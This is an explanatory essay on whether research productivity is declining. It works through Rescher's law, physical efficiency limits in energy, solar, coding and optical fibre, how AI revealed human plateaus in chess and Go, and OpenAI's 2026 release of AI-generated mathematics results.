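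On these figures, thirty years of slow growth came just before the fastest half-century, so a slow period does not reliably predict what comes next. Gordon could reply that electricity and the internal combustion engine already existed by 1900 and only had to spread, and that no invention of similar importance is ready to spread now. But Bakker and colleagues found that his "great inventions" accounted for slightly less than 40 percent of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. Much of the rest came from ordinary industries such as construction, farming and food. If growth came from so many industries, the lack of a new invention as important as electricity would matter less.

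The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in a VoxEU column, answering Gordon and other pessimists, that better instruments keep opening new fields. An improved microscope of the 1820s prepared the way for the germ theory of disease, and X-ray crystallography, developed in 1912, was crucial to discovering the structure of DNA forty years later. He answered the complaint that people have picked all the low-hanging fruit by writing that science builds "taller and taller ladders". He also argued that the demand for invention never ends because solutions create new problems, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

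The argument about new problems is better evidence that research will continue indefinitely than that progress will, since a new antibiotic that replaces a failed one may only restore the earlier level of protection. Mokyr's point about instruments is stronger, but it leaves out the resources needed to develop each better instrument.

### Rescher on endless science at a rising price

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already developed a theory about that cost in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He argued that researchers soon make most of the discoveries their instruments allow. To find more, they must study nature under more extreme conditions, such as higher energies or lower temperatures, and each extension costs far more than the last. But he thought science would never reach a final state, because new conditions reveal new phenomena and raise new questions.

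Rescher's law of logarithmic returns describes the consequence:

F = K × ln R

F is the number of first-rate discoveries so far, R is the total research effort so far, and K is a constant. Each doubling of total effort adds the same number of first-rate discoveries, so steady progress requires exponentially growing effort.

Suppose effort has long grown by 5 percent a year, which yields ten first-rate discoveries annually, and then stays constant. The law gives these results:

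| Years after effort stops growing | First-rate discoveries per year | Total since effort stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 139 |
| 180 | 1 | 461 |
| 1,980 | 0.1 | 921 |

Progress slows drastically but never stops, as with the unbounded idea production function. The two equations are equivalent if λ is 1 and each first-rate discovery improves technology by the same percentage. Rescher thus reached the central result of Charles Jones's 1995 growth model 17 years before Jones did.

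The logarithmic rule applies only to first-rate work. The number of lesser results grows faster, and the number of the most routine ones grows in proportion to effort. For example, under a square-root rule for work of intermediate quality, 100 times as many papers would include ten times as many important ones.

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the theory on publications in 19th-century mathematics and physics. The data largely confirmed it, including the prediction that output grows more slowly at higher levels of quality. But a square-root rule fitted the early phases of both disciplines better, and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly relative to the growth of the workforce. In mathematics, returns measured by the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms were constant or even increasing.

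Rescher's claim that science never ends depends on his premise that there is always something new to discover in nature under more extreme conditions. A logarithmic curve cannot prove the claim, because the number of records in Kortum's search model grows logarithmically whether or not there is a maximum. Rescher's forecast of a slowdown remains largely untested, because it applies once research effort stops growing. Price expected the growth of science to level off, but *Below the Surface* cites an estimate that scientific output has grown by about 5 percent a year since 1945.

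### What can failed predictions show?

The failures are good evidence that people judge badly how close they are to the end of discovery, but much weaker evidence that there is no end. Suppose a field's discoveries will last 300 years, and every 30 years someone announces that they have nearly run out. The first eight or nine announcements will be premature even though the discoveries are finite. After the sixth, the record would look the same as in a field that never runs out. Griliches accepts that there may be an end when he writes that it will undoubtedly come someday, but does not seem to have come yet.

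The list of failures also exaggerates how often such claims are wrong. People remember Michelson's speech because a revolution followed it, whereas a correct remark that a field was finished would attract little attention. The failures are also not all independent, since Merton and Stafford used the same kind of patent data from overlapping years. Michelson and Stent did not infer exhaustion from slower progress, so only a few cases really test that inference. In the clearest of these, the patent studies, the main fault was the use of patent counts as the measure. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips and crops don't depend on patent counts in the same way.

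Claims of exhaustion have been right about some narrow fields. Hansen cited a study of land settlement which concluded that no important areas were left to settle, and remarked that technology cannot make the world "bigger than it is". Griliches expects diminishing returns in any narrowly defined field, at least until a breakthrough redefines it.

The discovery of continents did end, but the rate of discovery would have been a poor guide to when. Europeans reached Australia in 1606 and did not sight Antarctica until 1820. A geographer in 1800 who concluded from nearly two centuries without a new continent that none remained would have been wrong, although only one was left.

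## What happens as a technology nears a physical limit?

For some technologies, engineers can calculate how much improvement is left instead of inferring it from the pace of discovery. They use a physical law, usually the conservation of energy, to work out the best result any device could achieve.

Ammonia, the raw material of most nitrogen fertiliser, is a simple case. Burning a tonne of it releases nearly 19 gigajoules (GJ), so making a tonne must take at least about that much energy. The trade publisher BCInsight (2023) gives 19 GJ as the theoretical minimum and reports that the earliest plants used over 200. Those plants were less than 10 percent efficient, so their efficiency could improve more than tenfold.

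Efficiency, written η, is the useful output of a device divided by its input. If η cannot exceed 1, it can rise by a factor of at most 1/η. A motor with an efficiency of 95 percent can therefore become only about 5 percent more efficient (1/0.95 = 1.053), no matter how many researchers work on it. If its efficiency rose by 2 percent a year, it would reach the limit in less than three years.

The rule holds only if η measures performance as a share of the true maximum. Air conditioners can exceed 100 percent efficiency because they use electricity to move heat instead of making it. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* (Paoli and Cullen, 2019) reports an efficiency of 850 percent for the best models and estimates the limit at 900 to 1,100 percent, so those models can still improve by 6 to 29 percent.

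### Ideal and practical limits

An ideal limit follows from general physical laws alone. A practical limit also allows for unavoidable losses in real materials, such as friction. Paoli and Cullen calculated practical limits for engines, motors, boilers and lamps. They left out cost and manufacturing problems, which change over time.

Conservation of energy limits the efficiency of a gas-fired power plant to 100 percent. Carnot's theorem sets a stricter limit, because a machine that runs on heat can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of it into work, where T₁ is the temperature of the hottest gas and T₂ is that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. With gas at 2,000 K and surroundings at 288 K, the limit is 86 percent. Paoli and Cullen think better materials could let jet engines withstand 1,900 to 2,100 K. Friction and imperfect heat transfer reduce the practical limit further.

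The difference between ideal and practical limits matters most when a technology is close to both. A silicon solar cell cannot use photons below a certain energy, called the band gap, and it loses any energy above the band gap as heat. William Shockley and Hans Queisser used this trade-off to derive an ideal limit for cells made of a single material. *How absorber chemistry shapes sustainability, stability and end-of-life options* puts this limit at about 33 percent for the best possible band gap and 32.2 percent for silicon.

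Silicon also loses energy to Auger recombination, in which an electron that could have contributed to the current passes its energy to another electron, which loses it as heat. *Perovskite/silicon tandem solar cells* (2020) therefore uses a practical limit of 29.4 percent. The best silicon cell is now 28.29 percent efficient, so its efficiency could rise by 14 percent of its current value under the ideal limit but by only 4 percent under the practical one.

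Practical limits are less certain than ideal ones, because they depend on judgements about what materials can do. For motors of 5 to 20 kilowatts, Paoli and Cullen estimate a practical limit of 94.7 to 95.4 percent efficiency, but they list a best available efficiency of 96.5 percent.

### Five mature technologies

The table compares five technologies with their limits. The limit for power plants is the 86 percent calculated above, but the practical limit for a real plant would be lower.

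| Technology | Earlier performance | Best performance | Limit | Largest possible further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia synthesis, energy per tonne | over 200 GJ (earliest plants) | 28 GJ (2007) | 19 GJ | 47% |
| Combined-cycle power plants | 60.75% (2011) | 64.18% (2024) | 86% | 33% |
| Silicon solar cells | 25.6% (2015) | 28.29% (2026) | 29.4% | 4% |
| Large electric motors | 99.05% (2017) | 99.13% (2025) | 100% | 0.9% |
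| Error-correcting codes, power above the minimum | 17% (1993) | 0.1% (2001) | 0% | 0.1% |

Improvements in the energy efficiency of ammonia synthesis have become smaller, as one would expect near a physical limit. Energy use fell from over 200 GJ per tonne to about 60 in the 1960s and then to 28 in the newest designs, according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science. The first step was more than a threefold improvement and the second about twofold, and any later step must be less than 1.5-fold.

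Efficiency gains in large motors are already tiny. The engineering company ABB set a record of 99.05 percent in 2017 and beat it in 2025 with 99.13 percent, as reported in Control Global's *ABB motor sets new world record by achieving 99.13% energy efficiency* (2025). The newer motor does only 0.08 percent more work with the same electricity, but it wastes about 8 percent less energy, because losses fell from 0.95 to 0.87 percent. Losses can keep halving forever, but together those halvings would add less than 1 percent to the motor's output.

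Error-correcting codes came closest to their limit. They add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors caused by noise. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that a channel with random background noise has a maximum rate of reliable communication:

C = B × log₂(1 + P/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, P is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. A good enough code can make errors as rare as one likes at rates below C, but no code can do this at rates above C.

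Shannon proved that such codes exist but did not provide a practical one. *Protograph-Based Low-Density Parity-Check Hadamard Codes* (2020) recounts that in 1993 the turbo codes of Berrou and coauthors came within 0.7 decibels of the limit, meaning they needed about 17 percent more power than the theoretical minimum. *An efficient joint source-channel coding for a D-dimensional array* cites a 2001 design by Chung and coauthors that came within 0.0045 decibels, or about 0.1 percent more power than the minimum. Codes this close to the limit need very long blocks of data, which cause delays, so everyday systems stay a little further from it.

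### Progress does not always slow near the limit

Combined-cycle power plants burn gas in one turbine and use its hot exhaust to make steam for a second. A Siemens plant in Bavaria reached 60.75 percent efficiency in 2011, according to *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011). The record rose to 62.22 percent in 2016 and to 64.18 percent in 2024, the current figure in Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*. The annual gain barely shrank, from about 0.3 percentage points in the first period to 0.25 in the second. The manufacturer GE says a gain of 1 percent normally takes ten years of development, but the record has risen more than twice as fast.

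The record efficiency of silicon solar cells has even risen faster since 2024, by about 0.4 percentage points a year compared with about 0.2 before. *Towards the efficiency limits of silicon solar cells* (2015) gives a record of 25.6 percent. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi reached 27.3 percent in May 2024, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2024), and set its latest record, 28.29 percent, in September 2026, according to *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency* (Bellini, 2026).

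If cells kept improving this quickly, they would reach the 29.4 percent limit in less than three years, so progress must soon slow. But the record alone shows no sign of a slowdown. Under the simplest bounded growth equation, the pace would have roughly halved after 2024 if effort had stayed constant, because the remaining distance to the limit was about half as large. The pace doubled instead, which under this equation would require about four times as much effort. Such an increase is plausible in a fast-growing industry, but nobody can check it without a count of researchers.

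Measurement methods also matter more near the limit. LONGi's 28.1 percent cell was tested with its edges shaded, and a different cell tested without shading reached 27.8 percent, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). That 0.3-point difference is larger than the record's improvement from 28.04 to 28.29 percent between January and September 2026.

### Where research goes next

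Engineers keep working on a nearly perfect device if it is large enough for small gains to pay. ABB expects its 99.13 percent efficient motor, built for an Indian steel plant, to save about $6 million of electricity over 25 years. It says the investment in efficiency will pay for itself in just over three months, which implies a cost of about $65,000 if the savings are even over time.

As a technology nears a physical limit, spreading the best existing version often becomes worth more than improving it. The average ammonia plant used 36 GJ per tonne in 2014, down from 37.5 GJ in 2003, according to Ammonia Industry's *Ammonia technology portfolio*. Bringing the average plant to 28 GJ would cut its energy use by 22 percent without any new discovery. Paoli and Cullen reach the same conclusion for most of the devices they studied.

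Researchers also turn to other goals. In solar cells, cost often matters more than record efficiency. *Drivers of Efficiency Breakthroughs* attributes the large production capacity of TOPCon, a silicon cell design, to its relatively low manufacturing cost. Siemens advertised its Bavarian plant partly for its flexibility, since it could supply more than 500 megawatts within half an hour.

A major goal in ammonia production is now to cut carbon emissions, for example by making hydrogen with renewable electricity instead of natural gas. The French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur notes that this may require rethinking the whole process. A low-emission plant may use more energy per tonne than the best gas-fed plant. An economist who measured progress only by energy use would then conclude that research had made the technology worse.

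Work on the old measure can also end. For half a century, coding researchers mainly tried to approach Shannon's limit on well-understood channels. Engineers then achieved reliable communication at rates within 1 percent of it, according to *Channel Coding*, a history of the field. A better code could hardly increase the rate on such channels. Researchers could still work on simpler decoders, or on channels whose strength fluctuates, as it does when a phone moves.

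Communication continued to improve because Shannon's limit applies to a given channel. A perfect code would end progress in coding, but engineers could still improve communication by raising the channel's capacity with a wider range of frequencies, a stronger signal or less noise.

### When only the design has a limit

Every calculation of a limit depends on an assumption about how the device works. If another device can perform the same function without meeting that assumption, the limit applies only to designs that meet it.

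How much a gas boiler can improve depends on how its efficiency is measured. The best home boilers turn about 93 percent of the fuel's energy into heat, so by that measure they have almost no room to improve. But a flame could do much more useful work than warming water to 60°C. Paoli and Cullen note that by this standard a home boiler is only about 15 percent efficient, which leaves room for almost a sevenfold improvement. Heat pumps achieve some of that improvement by moving heat into a house from outside, like an air conditioner in reverse.

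Electric filaments, which gave about 14 lumens per watt by 1990, have a low efficiency limit because they glow only when very hot. Tungsten melts at about 3,400°C, and below that temperature most of a filament's radiation is invisible infrared. An LED produces light directly when electrons lose energy in a semiconductor, so it does not need to be hot. In 2015 good LED lamps gave 107 lumens per watt, more than seven times the filament's figure, and Paoli and Cullen estimate a practical limit of 284 to 350.

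Murphy put the limit for white light from any source at 250 to 370 lumens per watt. The LED's own limit is about as high, so no successor to the LED can bring another sevenfold gain. A new design can help only while the function it serves still has room for improvement. An electric motor has almost none, since no machine can deliver more energy than it receives.

Tandem solar cells avoid the single-material limit by placing a layer of perovskite, a crystalline material with a larger band gap, on top of silicon. The top layer absorbs blue light at a high voltage and lets red light through to the silicon, so less energy turns into heat. In July, LONGi (2026) announced a tandem cell with an efficiency of 35.5 percent, above the 33.7 percent limit for single-junction cells. LONGi puts the limit for tandems at 43 percent, and a cell at that limit would be 21 percent more efficient than this one.

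#### Hollow optical fibres

Optical fibre had a limit that held for decades. Fibres carry data as pulses of light, and some of that light is lost along the way. Engineers measure this loss in decibels per kilometre (dB/km). At a loss of 0.14 dB/km, about 4 percent of the light remains after 100 kilometres.

Solid glass fibre scatters short wavelengths of light off tiny density variations that freeze into the glass during manufacture, and it absorbs long wavelengths. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (2026) explains that the combined loss is lowest at a wavelength of about 1.55 micrometres, where it is close to 0.14 dB/km. The lowest loss recorded in solid fibre fell only 9 percent between 1985 and 2024, from 0.154 to 0.1396 dB/km. Researchers looked for a glass more transparent than silica but failed to find one.

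A hollow fibre guides light through air inside a structure of thin glass tubes, so very little of the light touches glass. In 2025, *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre* (Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues) reported a loss of 0.091 dB/km, well below the limit for solid glass. At that loss, about 12 percent of the light would remain after 100 kilometres, three times as much as in the best solid fibre.

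This result is well supported. The team's first fibre was only 4 kilometres long, and three methods of measuring its loss gave values between 0.055 and 0.11 dB/km. So they made a 15-kilometre fibre and measured how much light came through before and after cutting off most of its length. Four such tests averaged 0.091 dB/km, and a separate method gave 0.095 dB/km. *Energy-Efficient Hollow-Core Fibre Transmission* (2026) cites a later fibre with a loss of 0.052 dB/km over 40 kilometres, and *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026) reports that fibres in production have losses of 0.10 to 0.15 dB/km.

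Hollow fibres will also have a limit. A wider core reduces both leakage and scattering from the glass surfaces, but makes the fibre more sensitive to tiny bends. Petrovich and colleagues calculate that a stiffer fibre with a core of 50 micrometres could reach 0.018 dB/km, but its minimum bend radius would be 16 centimetres, compared with about 4 centimetres for their present fibre.

The record for low-loss fibre barely improved in the four decades before 2025, and someone who studied only that record might have concluded that all fibre had reached its ceiling, when only solid glass fibre had. Research on hollow fibres was extremely productive even as research on solid ones achieved almost nothing. Hollow-fibre losses fell more than 100-fold in a decade, according to *First Triple Nested Antiresonant Nodeless Hollow Core Fiber* (2025). The record did not show this progress because hollow fibres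 still lost 0.65 dB/km in 2019, more than four times as much as solid ones.

LEDs, tandem cells and hollow fibres are all successes, so they do not show how often a better design turns up. They do show that economists cannot tell from the old design's record whether a better one will turn up. Economists would have to examine the assumptions behind the old design's limit and ask whether a device could do the same job without meeting them.

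### How much of the economy is near a limit?

Energy conversion is the easiest part of the economy to assess because its limits are the best understood. Paoli and Cullen estimate that British engines, boilers, motors and other devices turned 69 percent of the energy they received in 2013 into useful forms. The figure would have been 79 percent with the best devices on the market and 88 percent with every device at its practical limit.

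The remaining improvement is therefore about 1.3-fold, enough to save a quarter of the energy. The possible savings are 46 percent in transport, 14 percent in buildings and only 8 percent in industry. An earlier global estimate by Cullen and Allwood, based on much more idealised limits, put the savings at 85 percent, which Paoli and Cullen consider unattainable.

These figures leave out better insulation, lighter cars and other ways to get more use from the same energy. Even a car with a perfect engine would use less fuel if it had less air resistance. So conversion devices can be near their limits while transport and heating as a whole are not.

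Energy is also a small part of total costs. If it makes up 6 percent of them, saving a quarter of it would raise TFP by about 1.5 percent, roughly one year's growth at the average American rate since the Second World War. By this reckoning, reaching the limits of energy conversion would have little effect on future growth.

Some economists think energy matters more than its share of costs suggests. Paoli and Cullen cite work by Robert Ayres and others in which useful energy helps explain economic growth. *An estimation of different minimum exergy return ratios required for society* (Court, 2019) places most of the gains in conversion efficiency between the 1940s and the 1970s, a period that overlaps with the fastest growth in American productivity. If Ayres is right, approaching the limits of engines and power plants could explain part of the slowdown that followed. But many other things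 changed in the 1970s, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

No one has calculated a comparable limit for most of the economy, such as the maximum efficiency of a hospital, a school or a piece of accounting software. Probably only a small share of the economy is close to a known physical limit, but nobody knows how much of the rest is far from any limit.

None of the series that Bloom and colleagues used to measure research productivity covers a technology this close to a calculated efficiency limit. Computer chips may come nearest, because their parts are approaching atomic dimensions, but the chip series counts transistors, which doesn't measure efficiency. Bloom and colleagues had to leave out the price of light, which would have been a better test.

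Such a series would probably look very different from existing ones, because measured β rises steeply near a ceiling. In the simplest bounded equation, the ceiling adds about 25 to β for silicon cells, which are at 96 percent of their practical limit, and more than 100 for ABB's motor. By comparison, the highest β in Bloom and colleagues' main results is 7.2, for corn.

Economy-wide figures could easily hide a few technologies that have reached their limits. If a tenth of the economy stopped improving and the rest continued as before, annual TFP growth would fall from 1.5 percent to 1.35 percent. Ordinary fluctuations in TFP are much larger than that.

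## What did AI reveal about human plateaus in chess and Go?

Chess and Go have a ceiling, because no player can improve on perfect play. Nobody can calculate how strong a perfect player would be, but computer programs now play far better than any person. Researchers can compare human moves with the programs' moves to estimate how much room for improvement was left when human play stopped getting better.

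### How far ahead are the engines?

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 44 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

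Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was rated 2804 in December 2026, his lowest rating since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Chess programs, usually called engines, are rated much higher. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another. Taken literally, the lower rating means that Carlsen could expect no wins and about one draw in 180 games against it, and the higher rating means one draw in more than 800.

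Neither prediction is reliable, because a rating measures strength only relative to other players in the same pool. The engines on these lists play each other, not people, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change their expected scores. Both lists also use shuffled starting positions, whereas Carlsen's rating comes from standard chess.

A time handicap allows a more direct comparison. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of his thinking time, or about 11 seconds to his three hours. The estimate did not come from a match, but the engine has improved a great deal since. Stockfish 17 and 18 were each up to 46 points stronger than the version before, and Stockfish 19 was up to 44 points stronger.

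### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, traces Go rulebooks back to the year 557 and calculates that there are about 94 quadrillion different ways to play the first seven moves. Players could try only a tiny fraction of these, so they relied heavily on tradition and on the judgement of the strongest players. For example, one reply in a common opening had become increasingly popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate, but it disappeared from professional play soon after Go Seigen, one of the best players of the century, criticised it in 1996.

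AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Lee was widely considered one of the four best players in the world, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its move 37 was of a kind that professionals considered bad, as *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) explains. Many players watching on a screen thought someone had put the stone in the wrong place. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

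AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so it might only have refined the human tradition. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. That version had beaten the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 a few months earlier, and Ke concluded from his defeat that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Beheim gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and puts no human above 3,900. DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached a superhuman level in chess, also without human games.

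AlphaGo Zero did not face the burden of knowledge, because it did not need to study what earlier generations of players had found. It rediscovered much of this knowledge by playing far more games than any person could in a lifetime.

### Sixty-six flat years

To find out whether human play had reached a plateau, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The score for each human decision was

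decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gave a 55 percent chance of winning and the human's gave 52 percent, the decision scored 97. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each decision, or 58 billion in all.

Decision quality barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. After superhuman programs arrived, the average score for familiar moves was 0.60 points higher. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, and over those 30 moves the gain would add about 18 percentage points to a player's chance of beating an opponent who had not improved.

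In Beheim's database, the number of recorded games and players grew exponentially after 1945, partly because more records of recent games exist. An economist who divided the improvement in decision quality by the number of players would have found that research productivity in Go was close to zero, and might have wrongly concluded that players had reached a ceiling, shortly before programs found better moves.

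The flat line may understate earlier progress. Shin and colleagues controlled for differences between players, so their yearly estimates depend on how each player's play changed over time. If each generation started out better than the last and then stayed at its own level, the estimates would miss most of that improvement. They would still show that experienced players had found few better moves during their careers, and that this changed abruptly after 2016.

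Players also became more adventurous. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. As the database grew, this move tended to come later, but after 2016 it began to come earlier. New moves also improved, from 0.61 points below familiar ones before superhuman AI to 0.09 points below afterwards.

However, these new moves directly account for only about 3 percent of the overall improvement. Their own quality rose by 1.11 points, but each game has just one of them among its first 60 moves. Novelty could have had a larger indirect effect if an early departure from tradition led to positions that players then handled better. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that novelty caused the improvement.

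### New ideas or memorised moves?

Professionals might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the rest still rose after 2016.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply. These moves improved too.
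- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, which would interrupt a memorised sequence. The replies also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated just before the arrival of superhuman AI, so that human copies of those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

This is good evidence that players did more than repeat exact sequences. It can't show how much they understood, because a player could also memorise a program's second choice or a local pattern that is useful in many positions. KataGo is also not an entirely neutral measure, since players who trained with similar programs may have learned to favour the same moves, including any mistaken ones.

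Access to AI seems to have caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the South Korean army, who could not use the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also reports a study by Choi and coauthors in which the improvement levelled off at about 2 percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones.

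Other measures suggest that the change in style was smaller or started earlier. Beheim found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, because Beheim's measures include the first two moves, and players can begin in a familiar way but depart from tradition soon afterwards. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) notes that the diversity of openings peaked in the early 1980s, so AI did not start its decline.

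Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly unsettled areas of the board depended on one another. In professional games, this dependence was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise in 2008, soon after the first moderately strong programs appeared. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a higher level than before. They also found that human error rates rise steadily as fights accumulate in the middle of a game, while AI error rates seem to stay low.

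After a short burst of improvement, human Go players still lagged behind AI programs, which suggests that they had reached a new limit on what they could learn or calculate. Without stronger programs for comparison, an observer in 2020 might have concluded that AI had uncovered the last few good ideas in Go.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether chess experts could learn concepts that existed only inside AlphaZero. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes for each position. To find these directions, they compared the activations for the plan AlphaZero selected with those for plans it had searched but not selected.

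Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because activations from human games could represent these concepts as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could.

In one example, White moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance near Black's king, then retreats it. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. The sacrifice works only because the pawn advance left a weakness. The grandmaster who saw this position chose a more natural bishop move and missed the idea.

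Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

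The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this only a proof of concept, because the sample is so small and some puzzles may have been easier than others. The grandmasters may also have learned simply to look for strange moves. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no comparison group that studied difficult puzzles unrelated to these concepts. Still, the results suggest that humans can learn some of what AlphaZero found, even though the best players had not found it themselves.

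### How close are machines to perfect play?

Some simpler games have already reached their ceiling. A game is weakly solved when people know the result of perfect play from the starting position and have a practical strategy for either side to achieve it. Checkers had already been weakly solved when *Othello is Solved* (2023) announced a weak solution for Othello. Perfect play leads to a draw in both games, so no further research could find a way to force a win from the start. Human experts had correctly predicted the result for Othello but could not prove it.

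Chess and Go are far too large for anyone to have solved them this way. If perfect chess is also a draw, as most experts believe, then nearly perfect engines should draw almost all their games from balanced positions. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder reports that a January 2026 version of Stockfish drew 62 percent of 27,000 short games against other strong engines and lost 5 percent. Against its two most successful opponents, it drew 69 percent. In *CCRL draw percentage?*, written a decade earlier, the forum user clumma counted draws in 49 percent of one leading engine's games and 57 percent of another's. The rise is consistent with engines nearing a ceiling, but the tests used different opponents and possibly different time limits and starting positions.

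Frequent draws would also limit how high a rating can go. Suppose an engine drew 90 percent of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest. It would score 45 percent, so the perfect player's rating would be only 35 points higher. Nobody knows how often Stockfish could draw against such a player. Its recent gains show that earlier versions had not reached the ceiling, at least from the positions its developers use for testing.

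On one of Banks's lists, the five best engines are within 21 points of each other. They may be approaching the same limit, but they also share methods and data. For example, Stockfish's developers used a neural network from the rival Leela project to score the training positions for version 19. Engines that learn from each other could level off together well below perfect play, as human players did.

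AlphaGo Master won every game of its match against the best human Go player. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points, so Master must have been at least roughly that far below perfect play.

### Why research is harder than a game

The history of Go shows that a community of full-time experts can stop improving for decades while much better ideas remain undiscovered, even though they already know all the rules. It does not show how often this happens in research, because games are unusually favourable to AI. The rules are fixed and completely known, and every game has a clear result. Practice takes only computing time, and a program's game against itself is as real as any other. A simulated drug trial, by contrast, is only as good as the model of the human body it uses, and a real trial can take years.

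Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to check there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. Cerioli and colleagues similarly note that Go players can see the whole position, whereas decision-makers in nature and the economy have incomplete information and noisy results. KataGo graded human moves using 58 billion simulated continuations, and no laboratory could run that many experiments. Mathematics is closer to a game because computers can check proofs.

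Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving, while every chess player has the same goal. This makes research harder to automate but leaves more room for progress. Engineers can replace a solid glass fibre with a hollow one, but a chess player cannot add a new piece when the old ones offer no further advantage.

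## What did AI find in mathematics where people had stalled?

AI systems can test their ideas almost as easily in mathematics as in Go, and mathematicians keep lists of problems that have gone unsolved for decades. If people stalled on these problems because there was nothing left to find, AI should have stalled too.

In February 2026, OpenAI was still testing a model on ten research problems that their creators had already solved (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). By August, it had new results on ten long-standing open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total computing cost of finding them at roughly $2,000.

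### Hundreds of results in one release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 were about 9 percent of the total. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

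*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. For 42 percent, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the rest are general proofs.

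Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the cost per result was about eleven times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000. Even the top of that range is far less than a mathematician's annual salary, though it leaves out the cost of training the model.

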